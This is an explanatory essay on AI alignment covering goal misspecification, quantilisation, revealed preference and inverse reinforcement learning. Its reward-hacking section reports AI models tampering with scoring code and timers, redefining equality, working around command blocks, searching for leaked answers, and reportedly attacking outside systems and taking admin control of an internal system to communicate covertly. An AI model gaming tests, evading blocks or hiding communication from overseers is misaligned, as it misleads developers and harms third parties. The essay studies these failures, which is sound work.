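Soares's second example concerned the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had suggested that a machine would be curious and creative if its goal were to keep finding new patterns that let it compress what it had observed. Soares replied that the machine could score higher by encrypting very regular data, showing itself the result and then revealing the key. The data would look random until the key suddenly made it compressible. Scientific discovery involves something like compression, but the highest-scoring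 way to compress data might involve no science. Soares called this problem "unforeseen maximums".

### Banning the bad plans

The obvious response is to patch the goal, as the user of the Outcome Pump tried to do. Suppose that the machine in Hibbard's proposal has four plans, again with invented numbers:

| Plan | Smiles at any one time |
|---|---|
| Build 10,000 smiling models | 10,000 |
| Keep 100 people on euphoric drugs | 100 |
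| Stimulate the pleasure centres of 100 people's brains | 99 |
| Help 100 people to live well | 60 |

A plan that lets people live well scores only 60, because people with good lives don't smile all the time. If the designers require the smiles to come from real people, the machine will drug them. If the designers then ban drugs, it will stimulate people's brains directly. Soares described this sequence and explained that each ban rules out one way to get a high count, but the machine still maximises the count, so it uses the best way left. The patches work only once the designers have banned every plan that scores more than 60, including any they haven't thought of. Soares thought it imprudent to build such a machine even if the designers expected its search for bad plans to find nothing.

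Something similar has happened with AI systems that write code. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey published by MIRI, Rogero (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The team's AI agents then tried to get around the block with other commands. Patches are still worth making, and Rogero found general agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating. But test designers can watch what happens and patch again, which they may not be able to do with a machine that resists correction.

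A single very broad patch might do better than many narrow ones. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, disagreed about how much such a patch would achieve. Hibbard thought that any reasonable way of combining people's preferences would give human extinction almost the lowest possible value, so a machine with the resulting goal would not exterminate people to reuse their atoms. Muehlhauser replied that designers would still have to define what counts as a human. He also listed futures without extinction that people would hate, such as machines lobotomising everyone or keeping them in zoos. If Hibbard's suggestion worked, it would be a great gain because it would remove the worst outcome, but a machine could meet it and still ruin people's lives.

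### What real systems have done

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an early case in 2002. They used a genetic algorithm, which tries many designs, keeps the ones that score best and varies them, to develop an electronic circuit that would oscillate. Soares recounts that the algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby machines. In a simulation containing only the features that people had thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced a standalone oscillator, but the real circuit board allowed other solutions.

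In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The boat went round in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. The program was far too simple to detect that it was doing anything wrong, since it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented.

In both cases, the designers left out a requirement. The circuit produced an oscillating signal but didn't have to generate it itself, and the boat collected points but didn't have to complete the course. The cases also show that a system doesn't need much intelligence to exploit a gap that is easy to find.

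A machine can also score well because the scoring is faulty. Researchers call both kinds of failure *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the narrower term "evaluation-mechanic exploitation" for attacks on a test's machinery, such as the program that marks the answers. The difference matters because a designer could list everything people value and still write buggy code to measure it.

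METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several clear examples of faulty scoring. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code compared the program's output with a correct answer and timed the program. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer and returned that. It also disabled a function that the timer relied on, so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 changed the meaning of "equals" so that any answer would match the right one. METR wanted programs that were fast and correct, and the scoring code was supposed to check for both, but it lacked defences against programs that read its memory or changed how it worked.

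o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of METR's tasks, but on one AI research task it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that the difference might be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on the research tasks. Unlike the program that steered the boat, o3 could recognise that its approach went against what the user wanted. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times.

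On a different task, METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat, with 20 runs for each version of the instructions. According to results Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer had probably intended. Twenty runs are too few to show that the last instruction made o3 more likely to plan to cheat, but clearly neither request solved the problem.

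An incident in July 2026 fits Russell's argument much more closely. Rogero, drawing partly on a presentation by OpenAI staff, describes how OpenAI's models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, and on several other victims. The models were apparently trying to cheat on tests they had been assigned. A test score does not go down when a model damages someone else's computers, and the models were capable enough to find a way to raise their scores by attacking them. Before the attacks, OpenAI's models had spent more than two months exploiting an internal software management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI discovered this after a crash, removed their access and patched the weaknesses, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

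Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when their code passes a hidden set of tests. If the real solution is still stored in the project's files, a model can pass by finding it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) studied whether models would look for answers even when there were none to find. Gui ran each model three times on each of 20 problems from three large open-source projects, including Linux. Gui removed all later versions of the code and blocked internet access so that there were no answers to find.

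Nearly every model searched for the solution anyway, mainly on the hardest problems and usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models started with the project's recorded history, then went through its raw storage, and in some cases searched the whole disk. The reward omits any distinction between working out a solution and finding one, but this matters only if the training set-up is also faulty and leaves the solution where a model can find it. Gui argued that the models had learned this shortcut from training environments that did leak answers, and that it was not a sign of intelligence.

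This doesn't prove that today's models are the kind of optimisers these writers had in mind. METR pointed out that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests, so its behaviour there was evidence of habits it had probably learned in training, where cheating had earned rewards. METR also considered the cheating it saw relatively benign, because o3 described its methods openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

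More capable models don't always cheat more often, either. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third that found the opposite. There is better evidence that more capable models cheat in more elaborate ways. This fits Russell's argument more closely, since a wider search gives a machine more ways to sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out, including some much more harmful than driving a boat in circles.

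### Optimising less

If the problem comes from searching too hard, designers could build a machine that searches less. An extreme plan might score highest, but a machine that settled for an ordinary plan would rarely choose it. Soares called limited optimisation "a promising research avenue" and left it for others to explore.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical AI that makes widgets. It could make 10 by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, or 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible has a reason to take over the industry, and then the world, but one with the modest target of exactly 15 seems to have no such reason.

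But accidents and shortages make production uncertain. If v is the number of widgets and the AI's utility function is −(v − 15)², its expected score is:

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

Suppose that efficient methods produce either 13 or 17 widgets, with equal probability. The average is 15, but the variance is 4, so the expected score is −4. If the AI took control of its suppliers and narrowed the range to 14 or 16, the score would rise to −1. It could gain a little more by building spare factories or removing people who might get in its way. The AI may therefore do extreme things to hit an ordinary target with perfect reliability. Designers could penalise such measures, but they would have to specify which ones.

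Another option is to have the machine accept any plan that scores above some threshold. But a plan to build a second machine that maximises the score would pass, so the threshold doesn't reliably prevent extreme results.

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a method called *quantilisation*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the method starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The machine ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps, say, the top 10%, and picks one of those at random. The 10% is a share of the total probability, so an action that people often take fills more of it than one they rarely take.

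Suppose a person whose job is to make others happier would build a factory for smiling models one time in a million. A maximiser with Hibbard's goal would certainly build the factory, because that option has the highest score. A machine that picks from the top 10% would build it one time in 100,000, and one that picks from the top 1% would build it one time in 10,000. With the earlier numbers for the Outcome Pump, a machine that picks from the top 1% would choose the firefighters over the explosion 999 times in 1,000.

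The same reasoning gives a general guarantee. Keeping only the top fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If every action has some hidden cost, which can be zero but not negative, then:

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

A machine that picks from the top 10% therefore has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, or why. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random choice is very likely to be safe, but a thorough search for the apple that best fits a flawed description might turn up the rotten one.

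*When to use quantilization*, an online analysis of Taylor's results, adds that no other strategy can offer a better guarantee when the hidden costs are unknown. A maximiser offers no such guarantee, because it always chooses the same action, which could have an enormous hidden cost. Rewarding the machine for resembling a person as well as for its score doesn't fix this, since the machine still tends to settle on one action.

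The main drawback of quantilisation is that the machine can do little that people wouldn't do, which removes much of the reason to build a very capable one. If curing a disease needs a plan that a person would come up with one time in a billion, a machine that picks from the top 1% will choose it at most one time in ten million. Designers can get better results by keeping a smaller fraction, but this weakens the guarantee in proportion.

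The risks also add up over many decisions. A machine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting disastrously in each decision has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 decisions. Taylor showed that standard quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

The guarantee is also only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where "trusted" distributions are supposed to come from. Human behaviour is the natural candidate, but using it assumes that people seldom cause the dangers they forget to mention when they write the goal. This is plausible for the smiling models, which nobody builds, but less plausible for harms that people cause all the time, such as pollution, which a machine that imitates people will cause too.

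## What a person's choices do and do not show about their values

Value inference uses people's behaviour as evidence of what they want, not as a model to copy. Whether this works depends on how much people's choices reveal about them. Economists have studied this question since the 1930s, and they claim less than their term "revealed preference" implies.

### What economists infer from choices

A *revealed preference* is one that an economist attributes to a person based solely on their choices. Alós-Ferrer and Granic's *Does choice change preferences?* traces the approach to work Paul Samuelson published in 1938 and 1948. Earlier economists had explained purchases by the satisfaction they bring, which nobody could measure. Samuelson tried to base the theory on the purchases alone.

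Suppose a shopper has £10 a week to spend on fruit. When apples and oranges cost £1 each, the shopper buys eight apples and two oranges. Five of each would also have cost £10, so the shopper has revealed a preference for the first basket over the second. The next week, apples cost 50p and oranges cost £1.50. Five of each still costs £10, but eight apples and two oranges now cost only £7. If the shopper buys five of each this time, they have turned down the basket they preferred a week earlier. Samuelson's theory assumes that people don't do this.

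Later economists extended the rule to longer chains of choices. If a person's choices never form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, an economist can find a utility function for which every purchase was the best one the person could afford. The economist can then narrow down what the person will buy at new prices, and can conclude that the person is no worse off by their own ranking if they can still afford last year's basket. If the person's choices between gambles meet stricter conditions, the economist can find a utility function that works with probabilities, like the heating controller's.

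A utility function fitted to a person's choices summarises those choices, but it need not describe anything the person cares about. Someone who loves apples and someone who eats them on a doctor's orders may buy the same number. A machine that tried to help the second person by supplying more apples would be pursuing the wrong goal, because that person wants to be healthy.

A utility function can also fit a person's choices while revealing very little about their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that values apples above oranges would explain this. A function that gives a score of one to exactly that sequence of purchases would also fit the data perfectly, but it would be useless for predicting the next purchase.

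Economists have usually accepted this limit on what choices show. Muehlhauser and Helm note that, since Milton Friedman's work in 1953, economists have insisted that people behave only "as if" they maximise utility. Neuroscientists have since found neurons in primates whose firing rates encode the expected value of the available actions, so utility may be more than a convenient way to describe choices. But these signals seem to depend on a shifting reference point, such as where the animal is looking or whether a person thinks they own the object, so they are better evidence of what drives a choice than of what the chooser would endorse.

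### False beliefs

In the simplest case, a person's choice doesn't match their values because they have the facts wrong. Yudkowsky imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him, because he wanted the diamond and would have asked for box B if he had known where it was.

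An economist can explain Fred's choice by attributing a belief to him as well as a preference, but cannot infer both from a single choice. Fred would also have picked box A if he had wanted to avoid the diamond and had thought it was in box B. The economist could offer Fred bets to find out where he thinks the diamond is, but would have to assume that Fred is trying to win them.

### Inconsistent choices

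Sometimes no utility function fits a person's choices, even when they know all the facts. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. In a common modern version, people make two choices:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

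Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies:

U($1m) > 0.89 × U($1m) + 0.10 × U($5m), so 0.11 × U($1m) > 0.10 × U($5m)

The second choice implies the opposite:

0.10 × U($5m) > 0.11 × U($1m)

No pair of numbers satisfies both. These people may be making a mistake about probabilities, which a machine should correct for. Or they may care about certainty itself, and would feel much worse about ending up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed million. An economist could allow for that by treating "nothing, after refusing a million" as a different outcome from plain "nothing". But freely redefining outcomes can make almost any set of choices look consistent, much as the second utility function did for the apples and oranges.

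Framing effects are harder to defend as values. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When they described the safer programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they told another group that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. A machine would infer from the first group's choices that people prefer to play safe with lives, and from the second group's that they prefer to gamble.

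### Temptation

Consistent choices can mislead too. Muehlhauser and Helm describe Mary, who wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't. If she buys a slice every afternoon, her choices break none of Samuelson's rules, and an economist would record a stable preference for cake.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. His example was an addict who craves a drug, wants not to act on the craving, and takes the drug anyway. The addict's behaviour shows which desire was stronger but not which one the addict wanted to act on. Muehlhauser and Helm add the case of Ryan, who no longer desires his wife after a brain injury and wishes he did. The desire he would like to have may not show up in his behaviour at all.

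They suggested a mechanism for part of this conflict. The brain seems to have a "model-free" system that repeats whatever was rewarding before, and a "model-based" system that works out an action's consequences. Mary's habit may come from the first and her wish to stop from the second. If so, her cake-eating is not a random slip, and anyone who assumes noisy rationality, meaning that people's mistakes are random, would misinterpret it.

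Mary's behaviour can, however, provide evidence that she wants to resist cake. She might walk home by a longer route to avoid the bakery, or ask her husband not to keep cake in the house. An observer would still have to decide whether her plan to resist or her choice to eat cake better reflects her values, and it is not obvious that the plan always does. Somebody on a needless and miserable diet may be better off eating the cake.

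### Duty and manners

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen objected that revealed preference leaves too little room for motives, and he distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who tries to stop torture because hearing about it makes them feel sick is acting from sympathy, and will feel better if they succeed. If hearing about it doesn't make them feel worse off, but they think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, they are acting from commitment. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for them.

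Sen illustrated the confusion with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is indignant when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which one the first would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," the first replies. The second then asks why he is complaining, since he got the smaller one.

An observer who watched the polite boy take the small apple would conclude that he likes small apples, but he took it because he values good manners. A machine that made the same mistake might keep giving him small apples. In a later paper, Sen described a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. Judged by the fruit alone, the guest is inconsistent, because they prefer nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. Their choices are consistent once table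 manners are considered, because taking the last apple is rude.

### Options nobody has had

People's choices reveal their preferences only between options they have had. The occupants of the house adjust the heating, but they have always had fresh air, so the log never shows them choosing between air and warmth. The controller could therefore fit the log perfectly and still seal the windows to keep the house warm.

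Yudkowsky made a similar point with a hypothetical hunter-gatherer, Fred, who has never heard of AI and may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is. Fred still would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips. None of his choices bear directly on this, so an observer would have to extrapolate from them.

This gap matters more for a capable machine than for an economist. Economists usually predict what people will do when the prices of familiar options change slightly. A machine that can invent new technologies will create options unlike any that people have faced, so it will have the least evidence about people's values when making the decisions that could change the most.

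### How well people know their own reasons

Muehlhauser and Helm doubted that asking people to explain their ambiguous choices would help a machine interpret them. Their main evidence was the experiment with swapped photographs, which Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) ran with 120 people and reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. Muehlhauser and Helm describe the participants as male, but 70 of them were women. Each person judged 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter used a card trick to swap the photographs for three pairs.

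Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting people who mentioned it later, they detected no more than 26% of the swaps. They missed it just as often when the two women looked quite different. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some participants gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others seemed to remember their real choice, including one who said they had chosen a solemn woman because she smiled. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*.

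Later experiments have found higher rates of detection. Participants detected about 34% of swaps between neutral faces in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, and 40.5% of the altered trials in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. A more serious challenge is that people may notice the swap and not report it.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes a test of this idea. In the first of two experiments, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which in eight trials showed them the wrong picture as their choice. They reported 56% of the swaps straight away. The researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pairs had been involved. Altogether, participants reported or correctly remembered 92% of the swaps. Their pupils also widened, a sign of surprise, at swaps they had not mentioned. Nine of the ten people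 who had said nothing during the experiment explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

Some of the original choice blindness researchers have defended the effect. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) gave 80 people a button labelled "I actually prefer the other face", but participants still accepted the swapped face 77% of the time. The paper also cites studies in which a wish to please the experimenter did not predict who accepted the swap. But in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable, which suggests that trust or politeness plays some part.

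The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed in 2012 that people don't know what they chose. The results are still a problem for a machine that learns from records of what people do and say, because many participants accepted a picture they had rejected and gave reasons for liking it, whether they were fooled or only being polite.

Muehlhauser and Helm's evidence about moral judgement has held up less well. They reported that people judge more or less harshly depending on whether they feel clean and whether they can smell fresh bread or an undetectably faint "fart spray". Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 studies in which experimenters provoked disgust before or during a moral judgement. On average, disgust made judgements slightly harsher, by 0.11 standard deviations, though disgusting tastes and smells had a larger effect.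 The average effect disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

*Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* reports that repeating two well-known 2008 experiments with far more participants produced no evidence that feeling clean makes people more lenient. Huang (2014), in a paper with the same title, replied that the effect depends on how much effort people put into their answers. Muehlhauser and Helm cited a different cleanliness experiment, from 2010, so the failed replication counts against the general idea more than against their source.

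Muehlhauser and Helm's argument does not depend on these findings, because the disease example is enough to show that describing a choice differently can change people's answers. If a passing smell does not change people's moral judgements, those judgements are somewhat steadier than Muehlhauser and Helm thought and would be easier for a machine to learn.

### What people click and what they say they want

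Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on an enormous scale. Their ranking systems predict which posts a user will click on, share or reply to, and treat this engagement as a sign that the user wants more posts like these. Researchers can check this inference by asking users.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American users of Twitter (now X) for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025). They collected the ten tweets that the ranking system would have shown each person first and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of them in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

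Twitter users rated the tweets chosen by its ranking system slightly higher overall than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose lower than the latest political tweets, by 0.18. The system also favoured tweets that expressed anger, by 0.47, and hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, so by the usual measure of revealed preference they preferred it.

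The gap was widest for posts that provoke people. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 with their answers to a questionnaire covering 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. Posts from accounts people had chosen to follow tended to reflect their stated values, while the posts X's algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict with those values.

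Replies seem to explain much of the difference. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that people often replied to posts that went against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but appeared to have an outsized influence on the ranking. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that the system's prediction of replies had been the largest cause of such posts. He said that the company had since given much more weight to likely replies to friends, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

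This result gives some hope for value inference, because users' behaviour did contain information about their values, especially in whom they followed. The system mistakenly treated an angry reply as a request for more, and engineers could improve it by interpreting replies differently. But they needed a measure other than engagement to notice the mistake, because the system had been raising engagement.

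People's stated preferences are also an imperfect standard. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' own ratings, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because the new feed had fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may also value an argument they would never ask for in a survey. Someone who replies to a false claim because they think somebody ought to correct it is acting from commitment, in Sen's sense, and may be sorry to see such posts disappear.

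A feed can also change the preferences it is meant to serve. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching people to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. A system that kept learning from these users would be learning partly from its own influence on them.

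### In defence of taking choices at face value

Economists still have good reasons to rely on choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer set out the case in their 2008 essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Economic data consist of choices, and economists build their models to explain and predict those choices. Finding that people are confused about their reasons does not refute such a model, because the model does not describe those reasons. Nobody can check what a person "really" wants the way they can check what the person bought.

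Respecting people's choices also has a political purpose, which is to protect them from those who claim to know their minds better than they do. If an official may decide that Mary's choice of cake does not count because she would reject it on reflection, the same official can discount her vote, her religion or her marriage. Yudkowsky wanted a machine to look beyond choices, but he took this danger seriously. He wrote that a helpful person should not guess at a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people guess badly and are too fond of interfering with others "for their own good". By that standard, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision.

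This is a strong argument as advice to governments, but it applies less well to a machine that needs a goal. An economist who leaves people to make their own choices doesn't need to know their reasons, since Mary can change her mind tomorrow and buy fruit. A machine that turns her past choices into a goal and pursues it for her relies on an assumption about what those choices meant. Treating every choice as correct is also an assumption, and in Fred's case it leads the machine to give him an empty box.

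The defence suggests a different design, in which the machine tells Fred where the diamond is and lets him choose again. This would correct many false beliefs without overriding anyone's choice. It would help Mary less, because she already knows what is in the cake, and it would be slow for a machine that makes thousands of decisions a day.

### Preferences built from reasons

Choices are an unreliable guide to a person's preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether preferences are the right thing to look for. They argue that preferences are "constructed, not basic", meaning that people work them out from their reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing.

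A preference only ranks one option above another and doesn't include the reason. This is true whether the preference is a tendency to choose the option, a liking for it or a considered judgement in its favour. Without the reason, it's hard to predict what the person would want in a new situation. Someone who turns down a job at a tobacco company may dislike the commute or object to selling cigarettes. If the company then offered to let them work from home, they would accept in the first case but not in the second.

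Many of the reasons involve what philosophers call thick concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health, which both describe and evaluate something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that applying these concepts can take a lot of thought. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, an observer has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. A machine with only a list of someone's past preferences for helpful actions might not recognise help in an unfamiliar form.

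They also argue that some values have no common scale. A person might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to rank these options and still not be indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the matter, and it may well not. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the person has to decide and moves abroad, an observer will record a preference for security over freedom that the person never had.

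Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people evaluate their options by several separate standards rather than a single ranking, weigh the results against each other where they can, and then decide. The weighing depends on context, so the same person may trade off the same values differently at work and at home. On this account, the Allais choices and the disease example are less surprising, because people form a preference from whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

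This describes hard choices better than a utility function does, but it makes inference harder, since an observer would have to recover the standards and the weighing from the final decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not contain enough information for that. They also grant that utility functions are usefully compact, and that learning a reward from people can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. Choosing a comfortable temperature for a house may be one.

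Fred had a settled preference for the diamond, and an observer who knew his beliefs could have found it. With broader goals, there may be no settled preference to find. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, people often don't have one about an option until they have thought about it, and nobody has yet thought about the options that only a very capable machine could create.

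## How a wrong model of human error distorts inferred values

Suppose a person does have settled preferences about lunch, as Fred did about the diamond. A machine that infers them from behaviour relies on an *error model*, an assumption about how people's actions depart from what would best serve their values. If the error model is wrong, the machine can infer the wrong values even if it records every action and calculates correctly.

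### From actions to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, hoped to use it to understand how people and animals learn, and to build agents that succeed at particular tasks. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, they also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a list of what to do in each situation.

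Their approach has three steps:

1. Record what the person does in each situation, and what each available action would lead to.
2. Assume that the person always takes the action that brings the most reward in total, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones.
3. Find the reward functions that would make all the recorded actions the best ones available.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes the condition in the last step roughly as follows. If the person takes action a* in situation s, then for every other action a:

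Σ P(s′ | s, a*) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the total reward the person can expect from situation s′ onwards. The action they took must lead to situations at least as good, on average, as any other action would.

Many reward functions make the recorded behaviour optimal. One that gives zero for everything always does, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore proposed choosing a reward function that makes the recorded behaviour better than the alternatives by a clear margin.

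The assumption that people always choose the best action is too strict for most human behaviour. If someone standing in the same spot sometimes picks a café meal and sometimes a doughnut, it implies that they value the two exactly equally. Researchers therefore often use noisy rationality instead, which makes better options more likely but not certain:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the choice)

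The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to choosing the best option every time. With two options, A and B, the formula lets an observer convert frequencies into values:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β × (utility of A − utility of B)

In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe used the same formula to model how people work out what others are trying to do. They showed 16 adults animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese. In one condition, the mouse always ran first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box. After one run, the participants still expected it to take the direct route from a new starting point. With each further run, they became more confident that it would go through the middle.

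Assuming noisy rationality leads to the same conclusion. Random error could easily explain one detour, but it is unlikely to produce the same detour four times, so the detour is probably part of the goal. This inference is reasonable for a mouse in a box, but when a person keeps making the same mistake, it wrongly treats the mistake as part of their goal.

### The doughnut and the café

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied a mistake of this kind, in which someone sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Invented numbers can illustrate how this mistake affects the inference. The person values a café meal at 10 and a doughnut at 6, but cares less about more distant rewards. A reward d steps away counts for its full value divided by 1 + d, which is called hyperbolic discounting.

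| Where the person is | Doughnut | Café meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, with the doughnut 3 steps away and the café 5 | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 | 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 |
| At the doughnut shop, with the café 2 steps away | 6 ÷ 1 = 6 | 10 ÷ 3 = 3.33 |

The person therefore sets out for the café, reaches the doughnut shop and buys a doughnut, even though they value the two meals the same as before. Evans and colleagues give a similar example with money. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

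Now suppose that a machine watches the person at the doughnut shop, where they buy a doughnut on 9 visits in 10. It assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 and ignores the delay before the café meal:

value of doughnut − value of café meal = ln(9 / 1) ≈ 2.2

The real difference is 6 − 10 = −4, so the machine ranks the two meals in the wrong order and overestimates the difference by more than 6 points. If the person had been noisily rational with β = 1, they would have bought the doughnut on fewer than 2 visits in 100.

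Collecting more data makes this worse, because the estimate becomes more precise without getting closer to −4. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1.5 to 2.9 after 100 visits, and from about 2.13 to 2.26 after 10,000.

The wrong answer also predicts the person's behaviour very well, as long as they keep visiting the same shop. Evans and colleagues make this point about a daily smoker who wishes they could quit, a case much like Frankfurt's addict. The error would show up only when the machine used what it had learned in a new way. If it ordered the person's lunch a day ahead, it would order a doughnut, although the person would choose the café if they decided that early.

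The practical success of inverse reinforcement learning is only limited evidence that it finds people's values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* quotes a description of the method's "great success" in predicting trajectories for self-driving vehicles, but a car that has learned to drive like a good driver is useful even if the method inferred the driver's motives wrongly.

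With the right error model, the machine could get the right answer from the same kind of data. If the person discounts as described and β = 1, they will set out for the café about 54% of the time and choose the doughnut about 94% of the time once they reach the shop. A machine that knows the discounting rule can turn these frequencies into two equations, where C is the value of the café meal and D is the value of the doughnut:

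C/6 − D/4 = 0.167

D − C/3 = 2.67

The only solution is C = 10 and D = 6.

### Inferring the mistake along with the values

It usually isn't clear in advance which mistake a person is making, so Evans and colleagues wrote a program that tests several possibilities at once. Each possibility combines what the person believes, how much they value each restaurant, whether and how steeply they discount the future, and how random their choices are. For each combination, the program calculates how likely the person would have been to take the route they took, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations are most probable.

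The program also distinguishes two kinds of people who discount hyperbolically. A "naive" person expects to stick to their plan, so they take the shortest route to the café and give in when they pass the doughnut shop. A "sophisticated" person knows they would give in and takes a longer route to avoid the shop, as Mary did with the bakery. Someone who simply prefers doughnuts would have no reason to take the longer route, so taking it is evidence that the person wants to eat at the café and that doughnuts tempt them.

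In one test, the program was given data on three trips by the same person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. A program that ignored temptation would infer that the person preferred doughnuts and treat the café visit as random error. The program that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. This probability rose when Evans and colleagues changed the program's starting assumptions to make very random behaviour less likely.

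They compared the program's conclusions with people's in three experiments:

- In the first, 120 people who already had evidence that the person liked the café rated explanations for the two routes. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the short route, and to avoiding it for the long one.
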